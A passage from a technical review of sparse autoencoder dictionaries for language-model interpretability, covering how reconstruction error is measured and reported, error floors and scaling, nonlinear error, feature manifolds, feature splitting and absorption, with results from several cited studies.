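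A tile needs a larger value than an aligned latent to contribute the same amount to PC1. In the example above, the two latents' values add up to $a/\cos\theta$, which is 5.8 times the value one aligned latent would need. A small L1 penalty should therefore make the choice between solutions less arbitrary. Delisle and Tan added the penalty $\beta\lVert z\rVert_1$ to the TopK loss on GPT-2 and trained five seeds at each strength. At $\beta = 0.3$, the matched share of the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5 and FVU outside PC1 stayed at 13.9%.

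This is good evidence that the training objective causes the instability, since reconstruction and sparsity hardly changed. The number of latents with intermediate alignment to PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300, so the penalty didn't simply gather PC1 into a few aligned latents. These intermediate latents still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them now recurred across seeds. In a separate GPT-2 experiment, the same $\beta$ silenced almost the entire dictionary, so the setting doesn't transfer automatically. ReLU dictionaries, which have an L1 penalty by design, had matches for at least 95% of their top 50 in all eight models tested. BatchTopK and a version of JumpReLU without learned thresholds had the same problem as TopK.

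The other remedy, which Delisle and Tan call bypass, takes PC1 away from the dictionary altogether:

1. Compute PC1 from the centered activations.
2. Subtract each activation's component along PC1, and train the dictionary on what is left.
3. When using the dictionary, add the original PC1 component and the mean back to the reconstruction.

| Model | Top 50 matched, standard | Top 50 matched, bypass | FVU outside PC1, standard | FVU outside PC1, bypass |
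|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 99.5% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6% | 92% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87% | 93.5% | 20.8% | 20.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92% | 94.5% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

Bypass improves reconstruction far more in Qwen than in the other models. Splicing Qwen's standard dictionary into the model raised the loss by 0.115, while the bypass version raised it by 0.065, which is 44% less. In the other models the reduction was between 0.6% and 11%. Qwen probably gains more because its standard dictionary used about 27 of its 64 active latents on partly PC1-aligned directions, even on ordinary tokens. Bypass stores one extra number per token, the PC1 component, but cutting $k$ to 63 to compensate kept 99% of the improvement in Qwen's FVU outside PC1.

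For an existing dictionary, one can exclude latents with an alignment of 0.01 or more from the ranking. This removes at most 4% of live latents, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 then have matches. Delisle and Tan also tested whether the top latents in the new ranking were more useful. They edited up to five latents to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are". On Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the original top 50 but worked 32% of the time with the filtered ranking. Success rose from 0% to 9% on GPT-2 and stayed at zero on Pythia-160M.

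In the Gemma models, where PC1 holds less of the variance, the standard rankings were already reproducible, but total FVU still understated the error outside PC1 by a factor of three to five. Llama falls in between because its massive activations occur mainly on the first token, and its tiles fire almost only there. With bypass, the matched share of the whole dictionary remains at 44–68%, so PC1 doesn't explain why so many ordinary latents fail to recur.

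### Better reconstruction without a better dictionary

Whitening made Sarawatula and Klindt's TopK dictionaries worse at reconstruction but better for classifiers that read a single latent. Their ReLU dictionaries changed the same way. Explained variance fell from 81% to 77%, and the spliced-loss score, measured against zeroed activations, fell from 98.0% to 95.4%. Classifier accuracy rose from 76% to 81%.

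Sarawatula and Klindt also report large gains for ReLU dictionaries on two tests of whether latents separate concepts. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) checks whether ablating a few latents can remove a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether ablating the latents for one class leaves classifiers for other classes intact. Neither score changed significantly for TopK dictionaries.

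These two gains are weak evidence. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the scores on artificial activations with known features. SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones, and TPP at its usual setting did not correlate with how well a dictionary recovered the true directions. The one-latent classifiers did better, with a rank correlation of 0.70 when the target was a single feature that the dictionary had room for. On a Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin estimated that the results of two single runs of this test must differ by about 3.5 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. Whitening's average gain was about 5.5 points.

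Whitening may improve the classifiers by evening out all the directions other than PC1. Removing PC1 is probably not the reason, because in Delisle and Tan's tests on other classification tasks, bypass changed the average accuracy of one-latent classifiers by between −2.6 and +1.8 points, depending on the model.

A dictionary with lower total FVU can damage the model more. When Delisle and Tan whitened Qwen's activations, total FVU rose to 2.4 times the standard value, but FVU outside PC1 fell from 32% to 20%, and the spliced loss improved from 2.50 to 2.46. About three quarters of the whitened dictionary's error lay along PC1, so the shortcut formula fails for it and one has to measure the error outside PC1 directly. On GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, whitening made the spliced loss slightly worse.

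*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a broader comparison, which trained over 200 dictionaries of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK gave the best spliced loss for a given L0, and the Matryoshka design came fifth. Yet for L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka dictionaries did best on five of the eight measures. One of the five was absorption, in which a general latent, such as one for words starting with S, does not activate on some of those words because a more specific latent activates instead. Two others were SCR and TPP, which makes Matryoshka's lead less certain, and its advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M.

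In Chanin's experiments, reconstruction error separated dictionaries more cleanly than any other measure and fluctuated least during training. It is therefore a precise measure, but not necessarily one of interpretability. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token, which could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, but would reveal no structure.

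### What to report with an FVU

Anyone reporting explained variance should first state which token positions the evaluation included and how long the texts were. Leaving out the first token lowers PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen it stays at 99.7%. If the Llama text doesn't begin with the usual start-of-text marker, PC1 still holds 91% after the first token is removed. Text length matters because the first token makes up a smaller share of a longer text. Delisle and Tan evaluated one published Pythia-160M dictionary on passages of 128 and 2,049 tokens. Its explained variance was 97.6% on the short passages and 88.1% on the long ones, although its FVU outside PC1 was slightly better on the long ones, at 17.8% instead of 19.4%.

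Normalization and filtering can change the score just as much. Before encoding a vector and measuring the error, Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of the vector's coordinates and scale it to unit length, so a token with massive activations counts no more than any other. For one of their GPT-2 dictionaries, FVU outside PC1 is 1.03 times the total FVU on the normalized vectors, but 10.9 times the total on the original ones. This ratio is typically about 1.05 for Gemma Scope, which leaves out special tokens, though it reaches 1.56 in a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. For Gemma Scope 2, which covers the newer Gemma 3, it is typically 2.1.

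The training data for Qwen Scope, a set of dictionaries for Qwen3, excluded extremely long vectors. When the evaluation includes them, one dictionary for layer 18 explains 85% of the variance, but its error outside PC1 is almost 16 times the variance there. When the longest 0.8% of vectors are dropped, its explained variance falls to 72%, and its error outside PC1 falls to 28% of the variance there.

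The report should also give PC1's share of the variance and the FVU outside PC1. The invented report gives a total FVU of 0.22 but neither of these figures. If PC1 held half the variance and the dictionary reconstructed PC1 perfectly, 44% of the remaining variance would be unexplained.

FVU should also be reported with L0, because more active latents give a closer reconstruction. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 dictionaries, FVU outside PC1 was 18% at $k = 32$, 15% at $k = 64$ and 11% at $k = 128$.

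A dictionary's explained variance can be compared with a baseline from principal component analysis (PCA) that uses about as many components as the dictionary has active latents. In GPT-2, the first component (PC1) alone explains 97% of the variance, so a dictionary's 99.6% is less impressive than it looks. Of the variance outside PC1, the next 64 components leave 54% unexplained, and choosing the best 64 separately for each token leaves 36%. The dictionary does clearly better than both, leaving 14%. For Qwen, the next 64 components leave 59%, the best 64 per token leave 47%, and the dictionary leaves 32%. Of Qwen's total variance, PC1 and the next 64 components together explain about 99.93%, and the dictionary explains 99.96%.

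## What the unexplained remainder consists of

The dictionaries that Delisle and Tan trained left 14% to 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. This remainder has four possible explanations. The dictionary may not have learned some features yet, perhaps because they are rare. The encoder may pick the wrong latents or give them the wrong values, even though better choices exist in the same dictionary. The activations may have structure that a sum of a few directions fits badly, such as a curved surface spread over many dimensions. The activations may also contain noise. Each explanation predicts different results when a researcher changes the dictionary or the encoder, or adds the missing part back to the reconstruction.

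| Candidate | Wider dictionary | Better encoder | Adding the missing part back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features not yet learned | Error falls | Little change | Predictions improve |
| Encoder failure | Little change | Error falls | Predictions improve |
| Structure that few directions fit badly | Error falls slowly | Little change | Predictions improve if the network uses it |
| Noise | Error falls very slowly | Little change | No change if the network ignores it |

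### A power law with a floor

Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of many widths on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to their error, measured as FVU on normalized activations. For a dictionary with $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active per token, the error is

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-a(k)} + B(k),$$

with $A(k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}$, $a(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 \ln k$ and $B(k) = e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$. The term containing $n$ shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. The floor, $B(k)$, depends only on the number of active latents. The table shows what the formula gives for $k = 64$.

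| Width | Error that falls with width | Floor | Floor's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 40% |
| 131,072 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 50% |
| about 1 million | 0.13 | 0.19 | 60% |
| about 16 million | 0.07 | 0.19 | 72% |

At this sparsity, halving the part of the error that falls with dictionary width takes a dictionary 37 times as wide. Using more active latents barely lowers the error floor, from 0.20 at $k = 32$ to 0.18 at $k = 128$.

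Gao and colleagues had not expected an error floor, because an arbitrarily wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly. They included one because the formula fitted much better with it. They don't fully understand why, but they suspect that the activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that error in the less structured components falls more slowly with width. Pure noise would be the extreme case, so they trained dictionaries on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions, the same number as GPT-2's activations. The error fell with dictionary width $n$ as $n^{-0.04}$ for the noise, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for GPT-2. Halving the error therefore takes a dictionary about 14 times as wide for GPT-2 and about 34 million times as wide for the noise.

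Reconstruction error on noise keeps falling as the dictionary widens, but it would look constant over any practical range of widths. A fitted error floor may therefore be a component that shrinks too slowly to measure, rather than a limit.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error vector $e = x - \hat{x}$ directly. They used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B. From 300 texts of 1,024 tokens, they excluded the first 200 positions of each text, where reconstruction is easier, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these, tested them on the rest, and reported $R^2$, the share of variance that the regression predicts.

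One regression predicted the squared length of the error from the activation. Its reported $R^2$ is 70–95%, although the layer-by-layer results are lower in the first few layers and drop steeply in the last few. The token's identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length and the model's loss were all worse predictors, except that token identity did better in the first few layers. Wide and narrow dictionaries also tended to have large errors on the same tokens. Multiplying a small dictionary's squared error lengths by a constant predicted a larger one's well.

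The other regression predicted the whole error vector, using the matrix $M$ that brings $Mx$ closest to $e$. Its $R^2$ ranged from 15% to 72%, and was lower for wider dictionaries and for higher L0. Shrinkage could explain some of this fit, but not all of it. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but if $M$ were only correcting for that, $Mx$ would point in almost the same direction as $x$, and the cosine between them was only about 0.5.

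These results show that the error has structure, at least in these models, but not that the predictable part consists of features. If a dictionary ignored ten directions completely, its error would be an exact linear function of the activation, even if those directions contained only noise.

Engels and colleagues call $Mx$ the linear error and the rest, $e - Mx$, the nonlinear error. The nonlinear FVU is the fraction of the variance that the reconstruction and the linear error together do not explain. The invented report has an FVU of 0.22, so a regression that predicted half of the error's variance would leave a nonlinear FVU of 0.11.

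A network whose features are all simple directions can still produce nonlinear error, meaning error that depends nonlinearly on the activation. Suppose a feature takes values $a$ spread evenly between 0 and 1 along one direction. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.5 reproduces $a$ exactly above the threshold and outputs zero below it, so the error is zero above 0.5 and $a$ below it. The best linear prediction of the error from $a$ captures 20% of the error's variance, so the other 80% counts as nonlinear.

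In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU was roughly constant across dictionary widths at a fixed L0, and it fell as L0 rose. In the other layers with enough dictionaries to check, it also fell somewhat with width. Engels and colleagues broke down the error by extrapolating from the 9B layer, using dictionaries with an L0 near 60. They drew a horizontal line through the nonlinear FVU and fitted a power law with a floor to the total FVU. The fitted floor was above the line, so they inferred that some linear error would remain even at very large widths. They attribute the error that disappears with width to features not yet learned. The estimated sizes of the permanent linear error and the missing-feature error depend on this extrapolation, but the values measured at the trained widths don't.

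### What the two parts contain

To test whether the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary, in which the two parts were about equally large. The new SAEs explained 46% of the variance in the linear error and 41% in the nonlinear error. Latents from the linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from a single dictionary. The 41% also shows that the nonlinear error contains a good deal of structure that an SAE can find.

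Engels and colleagues also compared how well a linear regression predicts the squared length of each part. If features are perpendicular and each is either off or on at a fixed strength $s_i$ along a direction $y_i$, the squared length of their sum is the total of $s_i^2$ over the active features. A linear regression can predict this exactly, because the total equals the dot product of the sum with $\sum_i s_i y_i$, taken over all features. The length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict than that of the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error is less like a sparse sum of features. The length of the original activations was almost perfectly predictable, which Engels and colleagues find reassuring for the idea that activations are such sums. However, a large constant offset $\mu$ would also make the squared length easy to predict, because $\lVert \mu + v \rVert^2 = \lVert\mu\rVert^2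 + 2\mu \cdot v + \lVert v \rVert^2$ is nearly linear in $v$ when $\mu$ is much longer than $v$.

Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstruction separately and measured the model's loss with the result spliced in. Each part recovered loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps recovered slightly more than expected.

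The evidence on encoder failure comes from gradient pursuit, a slower algorithm that chooses latents one at a time for each activation. With the same dictionary and number of active latents, it reduced total FVU by 3–5% but hardly changed nonlinear FVU, so the ordinary encoder's choices account for little of the nonlinear error. However, gradient pursuit is not guaranteed to find the best combination of latents, and it cannot correct decoder directions that are slightly wrong.

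The limit on active latents could produce much of the nonlinear error. If a token has more active features than the limit allows, the encoder drops the weakest, and these differ from token to token, as in the threshold example. This would explain why the nonlinear FVU depends more on L0 than on width, and why a better encoder with the same L0 barely reduces it. Engels and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

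They checked whether their method can tell sources of error apart when the answer is known. They took a dictionary's reconstructions as artificial activations, removed some latents, and added noise to either the input or the output. They estimated dense structure from the linear error that would remain at very large width, and this estimate had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise. The nonlinear error had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise, which stood for mistakes made by the SAE. The method failed on sums of random directions, so it depends on real activations resembling SAE reconstructions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that small changes to a real activation have little effect on the model's later layers, whereas activations assembled from SAE latents lack this stability.

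### Whether SAE errors are unusually harmful

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the true activation, and used KL divergence to measure the change in next-token probabilities. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. In the residual stream, it was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high for the reconstructions as for the random points. It was still more than twice as high when Gurnee replaced only one token's activation, so errors accumulating over many tokens did not explain the difference. Gurnee called the errors pathological and concluded that they are systematic.

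The conclusion that they are unusually harmful depends on the random baseline. For a small error with components $\delta_j$ along suitable perpendicular directions,

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j h_j\,\delta_j^2,$$

where $h_j$ is the sensitivity of the model's output to direction $j$. Suppose GPT-2 responded equally to a tenth of its 768 dimensions and ignored the rest. A random error would have about 10% of its squared length in the sensitive dimensions. An error of the same length with 40% there would do four times the damage. An SAE's error could easily be of this kind. It is a leftover from real activations, which presumably vary most in directions the network uses.

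In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) moved GPT-2's activations either towards another real activation or towards a more realistic random vector, drawn with the covariance of real activations. The output changed sooner when they moved towards a real activation. They did not test SAE errors, and Lee (2024) later pointed out a flaw in their comparison. They had computed each direction by subtracting the activation they were perturbing, so moving along it also removed part of that activation.

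*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) corrected this by using as its baseline the difference between two random activations, neither of them the one being perturbed. Compared with this baseline, the KL divergence from SAE errors in GPT-2 small no longer seemed pathologically high. Heimersheim has since written that the same baseline effects may explain much of the earlier difference between real and random directions.

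Gurnee's comparison shows that SAE errors are not spread evenly over all dimensions, and the later work does not contradict this. Lee and Heimersheim's comparison suggests that the errors do no more damage than ordinary variation of the same size. This removes the evidence that SAE training makes especially harmful mistakes, at least in GPT-2 small. The errors still do damage, because the loss with the reconstruction spliced in is just as high whichever baseline is used.

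### Feature manifolds

A network may represent some variables by a position on a curve or surface, called a feature manifold, instead of by a single direction. For example, it might arrange the months of the year in a circle. Four latents, one for each end of two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every point on a circle without error, with at most two active at once.

More latents can still lower the training loss. With four latents, the L1 norm for a point at angle $\theta$ is $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$, which averages $4/\pi \approx 1.27$ around the circle. A single latent aligned with the point would need a value of only 1. An SAE can therefore reduce its L1 penalty slightly by using many latents, each covering a short arc of the circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty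 on a circle and found that they used dozens of latents in this way before the loss levelled off.

Michaud and colleagues ask when this tiling would use up latents that could have represented rarer features. In their model, each latent serves only one feature and different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Training then amounts to choosing the number of latents $n_i$ for each feature so as to minimise

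$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs and $L_i$ is the loss on it. They assume that the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. An ordinary feature needs one latent, but the loss on a manifold keeps falling as $n^{-\beta}$.

When a dictionary represents one common manifold and many ordinary features, the gain from giving the manifold an $n$th latent is proportional to $n^{-(1+\beta)}$, and the gain from representing the $i$th ordinary feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The best allocation makes these gains equal, so $n$ grows as $i^{(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the manifold's latents increase in number faster than the ordinary features and eventually take up almost the whole dictionary. In one simulation with $\beta$ far below $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented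 only 3 million features.

In this model, when $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the total loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$ for a dictionary of $N$ latents, and most of the improvement comes from finer tiling. A smooth fall in error with width therefore does not show that the dictionary keeps finding features at the same rate.

Nobody has established whether real dictionaries are in this regime, because both exponents are unknown. Michaud and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on the manifold's shape. SAEs used thousands of latents on some artificial manifolds. But when the distance from the centre also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs did not tile the manifold and the loss levelled off early. If features in real networks vary similarly in strength, manifolds may cause little trouble. If an SAE heavily tiles a manifold with few dimensions, many latents should have a neighbour at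 a decoder cosine near 1, so researchers can look for tiling in an existing dictionary.

### How error scales in different layers

Gao and colleagues fitted their law to one layer of GPT-4. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted similar laws to 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries, covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 of Gemma 2 9B. They wanted to know whether the shape of a layer's activations predicts the width exponent, which measures how quickly the error falls as the dictionary gets wider.

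Zaher and colleagues use four measures of the shape of the surface where the activations lie. The two that matter most here are intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which one can move from a typical activation while staying on the surface. They estimate it from the distances between each activation and its two nearest neighbours. To measure curvature, they find the flat space that best fits an activation's neighbours and calculate the share of variance outside it. On a curved surface this share rises as the neighbourhood grows, so they calculate it for 30 neighbours and for 200 and take the difference.

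At $L_0 = 50$, curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation in the exponent between layers of the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. The exponent was smaller where curvature was higher. Because curvature and the exponent both change with depth, Zaher and colleagues also held out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their exponents from the other layers. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together gave an $R^2$ of 0.83 for the 2B model and 0.96 for the 9B model, better than any curve based on depth alone.

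This is good evidence that scaling varies with activation geometry in these two models. But both models belong to one family, and one team trained all the dictionaries with one method, so the relationship may differ elsewhere.

The evidence that curvature slows the fall in error is weaker, because most layers had dictionaries of only two widths. Two widths are enough to measure a slope, but not to tell whether the error is falling slowly or approaching a floor. For example, if quadrupling the width reduces the error from 0.20 to 0.115, the exponent is 0.4. Adding a floor of 0.20 to both errors lowers the measured exponent to 0.17, even though the error above the floor falls just as fast.

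Zaher and colleagues could fit floors at only six layers, three in each model. In the 2B model's three layers, the exponent dropped from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature increased when it was fitted without a floor, but stayed between 0.38 and 0.40 when it was fitted with one. Curvature therefore seems to predict the exponent fitted without a floor mainly because layers with more curvature have higher floors. Within each model, the fitted floors had the same order as curvature and intrinsic dimension, but three layers per model are too few to rule out coincidence or to tell the two measures apart.

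To separate the effects of intrinsic dimension and curvature, Zaher and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on 150 artificial surfaces in 128 dimensions, varying the two properties independently. For surfaces with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly error fell, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in error at the largest width, and intrinsic dimension explained 23%. The dictionaries reconstructed the 13 flat surfaces almost perfectly, but these were an easy case. No surface had more than 16 dimensions, so the 32 active latents could cover a flat one completely, with a pair of opposite latents for each dimension.

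Training length could also explain some of the fitted floors. Gemma Scope's dictionaries of about 16,000 latents trained on 4 billion tokens, and those of about a million latents on 16 billion. Zaher and colleagues estimate that the largest would need about 60 billion tokens to reach the same stage of training as the smaller ones, based on how training time grew with width in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Undertraining raises a wide dictionary's error, which flattens the curve and looks like a floor. In the first two layers of the 9B model, the wider of the two dictionaries had the higher error. Engels and colleagues' constant nonlinear FVU comes from the same collection, so it may partly reflect undertraining too.

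### Whether a floor proves nonlinear features

Zaher and colleagues argue that curvature can leave an error that adding latents to the dictionary cannot remove. The latents active on any token span a flat space, and a curved surface bends away from it. For a surface with $d$ dimensions, they expect a permanent error when $k$, the number of active latents per token, is smaller than $d + d(d+1)/2$. For 20 dimensions, which is typical of the six layers, this threshold is 230, far above the usual L0.

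The argument works if each group of latents has to cover a patch of fixed size, but a wider dictionary can use smaller patches, and a small enough patch of a smooth surface is almost flat. On a circle with one active latent, eight evenly spaced directions leave about 5% of the squared length unexplained, while eighty leave about 0.05%. Curvature therefore slows the fall in error but doesn't necessarily stop it. On a curved surface with $d$ dimensions, error with one active latent falls roughly as $n^{-2/d}$, where $n$ is the dictionary width. At 20 dimensions, halving the error takes a dictionary about a thousand times as wide, so the error would look like it had reached a floor in any real experiment. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether their wall persists at infinite width.

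A floor in reconstruction error is not proof that a network has features that are not directions. Noise, a long tail of rare features, undertraining or too few active latents could all produce a similar curve. Undertraining is unlikely to explain the GPT-4 floor, because Gao and colleagues trained those dictionaries until the error stopped improving, but the other three explanations remain possible.

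Curved features can also exist without a floor, as the circle covered by four latents shows. The evidence for them comes from studies that looked for particular shapes in the activations. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama, and another study that found nonlinear, "onion-like" features in small recurrent networks trained on artificial tasks. To show that curved features cause a dictionary's error, a researcher would have to find such a shape in the error vectors and then show that the error shrinks when the dictionary can represent that shape.

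## What changes when the dictionary gets wider

The wider Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries had many more live latents than the narrowest one, even though a larger fraction of their latents were dead. Some of the extra latents may represent features the narrowest dictionary missed, while others may only split features it already covered.

In feature splitting, a wider dictionary divides one feature among several latents. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A wider dictionary had three latents in its place: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII characters. The team also conjectured that a wide enough dictionary might identify a set of "true features".

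### Why sparsity favours splitting

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give a small example in which splitting makes a code sparser although there is nothing more to find. The data have two features, A and B, each either present or absent, with directions $v_A$ and $v_B$. One dictionary has a latent for each feature, and both latents fire when both features are present. Another has three latents that never fire together: one for A without B, one for B without A, and one for A and B, with the direction $v_A + v_B$. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but their L0 differs:

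$$L_0^{\text{two}} = p_A + p_B, \qquad L_0^{\text{three}} = p_A + p_B - p_{AB},$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the probability that both features are present. The table works this out for two features that are each present 20% of the time.

| | Both present | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B independent | 4% | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 1.51 |
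| A and B correlated | 15% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 1.18 |

The three-latent code has the lower L0 whenever A and B sometimes occur together. An L1 penalty also favours it. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors and both features are present, the activations of two separate latents sum to 2, while a single combined latent with a unit-length direction needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Under TopK, the combined latent frees one of the $k$ places for another latent. In each case training can favour three latents, and counting them would give three features when there are only two.

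The last two columns illustrate a proposal by Ayonrinde and colleagues to prefer the dictionary with the shortest description instead. A latent that fires with probability $p$ takes on average $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits to record as on or off. By this measure, the third latent lengthens the description when A and B coincide by chance, but shortens it when they often occur together. This criterion limits splitting, but a short description isn't evidence that the network represents the data the same way.

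The number of combinations can grow much faster than the number of features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape with an L0 of 2, and nine latents, one for each combination, can do it with an L0 of 1. With ten colours and ten shapes, the same two schemes need 20 and 100 latents. A wider dictionary could therefore have five times as many live latents without representing any new feature.

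Splitting can even occur when features never combine. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues in which the data come from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two latents, for every penalty weight tested up to about 7.

Ayonrinde and colleagues saw a similar change of scale in dictionaries trained on images of handwritten digits. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, while wide ones with a low L0 learned shapes close to whole digits. The dictionary with the shortest description learned something like pen strokes. All of these dictionaries had the same reconstruction error, so the error could not show whether fragments, strokes or near-whole digits were the right unit.

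### New latents and reworked ones

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the hope of a true set directly. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). To test completeness they compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, by a method they call stitching:

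1. For each latent in the wider dictionary, find its highest decoder cosine with any latent in the narrower one.
2. If the cosine is below 0.7, add the latent to the narrower dictionary. Such latents usually lower the reconstruction error, so Leask and colleagues call them novel.
3. If the cosine is higher, adding the latent would write the same information twice. Remove the similar latents from the narrower dictionary and insert their counterparts from the wider one. These are called reconstruction latents.

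Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 latents of the narrowest. Adding these novel latents to the narrowest dictionary lowered its squared error by almost 10%, about half of the 18% difference between the two dictionaries. One novel latent fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. On inputs where this latent fired, error was 22% higher than on other inputs for the narrower dictionary and 13% higher for the wider one. This is good evidence that the narrower dictionary was missing information, so a wider dictionary does more than split existing latents.

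If the other 879 latents represent the same features as the narrower dictionary's 768, only about 110 of the extra latents came from splitting. But these dictionaries have only one or two latents per dimension, far fewer than usual, and the proportion may differ in wider ones. The 0.7 threshold is also a judgement. Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for Gemma Scope, and there is no clear gap in the cosines. A latent that combines three perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if the narrower dictionary had all three.

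Some reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the narrower dictionary, as one would expect from a "blue square" latent. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder whose training data are the decoder directions of another dictionary. Its 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active per direction, explained 55% of the variance in the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-latents for an Albert Einstein latent included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

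The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar width. Leask and colleagues conclude that wider dictionaries contain compositions of units that narrower ones represent separately, so their latents are not atomic. But this evidence concerns the dictionary's directions, and Shi and colleagues point out that the meta-SAE test involves neither activations nor interventions on the network. GPT-2 could have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction overlaps with the one for scientists, perhaps because both help predict similar words. The meta-SAE would break that feature down in the same way.

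### Absorption

A new latent can also change what an existing one detects. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 2B names the first letter of a word in *A is for Absorption* (2024). For each letter, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the activations) and looked for Gemma Scope latents that detected the same thing.

In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 3, one latent seemed to detect words starting with S. It did so fairly well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", which a probe for words starting with S classified correctly. Another latent, specific to "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the first latent's cosine, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount along the S direction.

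Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, and no other latent had a comparable effect. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from this latent, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent had therefore absorbed the general S latent's contribution on that word.

This happens because it increases sparsity. Suppose 25% of tokens start with S and 5% are "short". If both latents fire on "short", they add $0.20 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.30$ to L0. If the "short" latent writes both directions and the S latent does not fire, they add only 0.25 for the same reconstruction. With unit-length decoder directions, the L1 penalty also falls from 0.30 to about 0.27.

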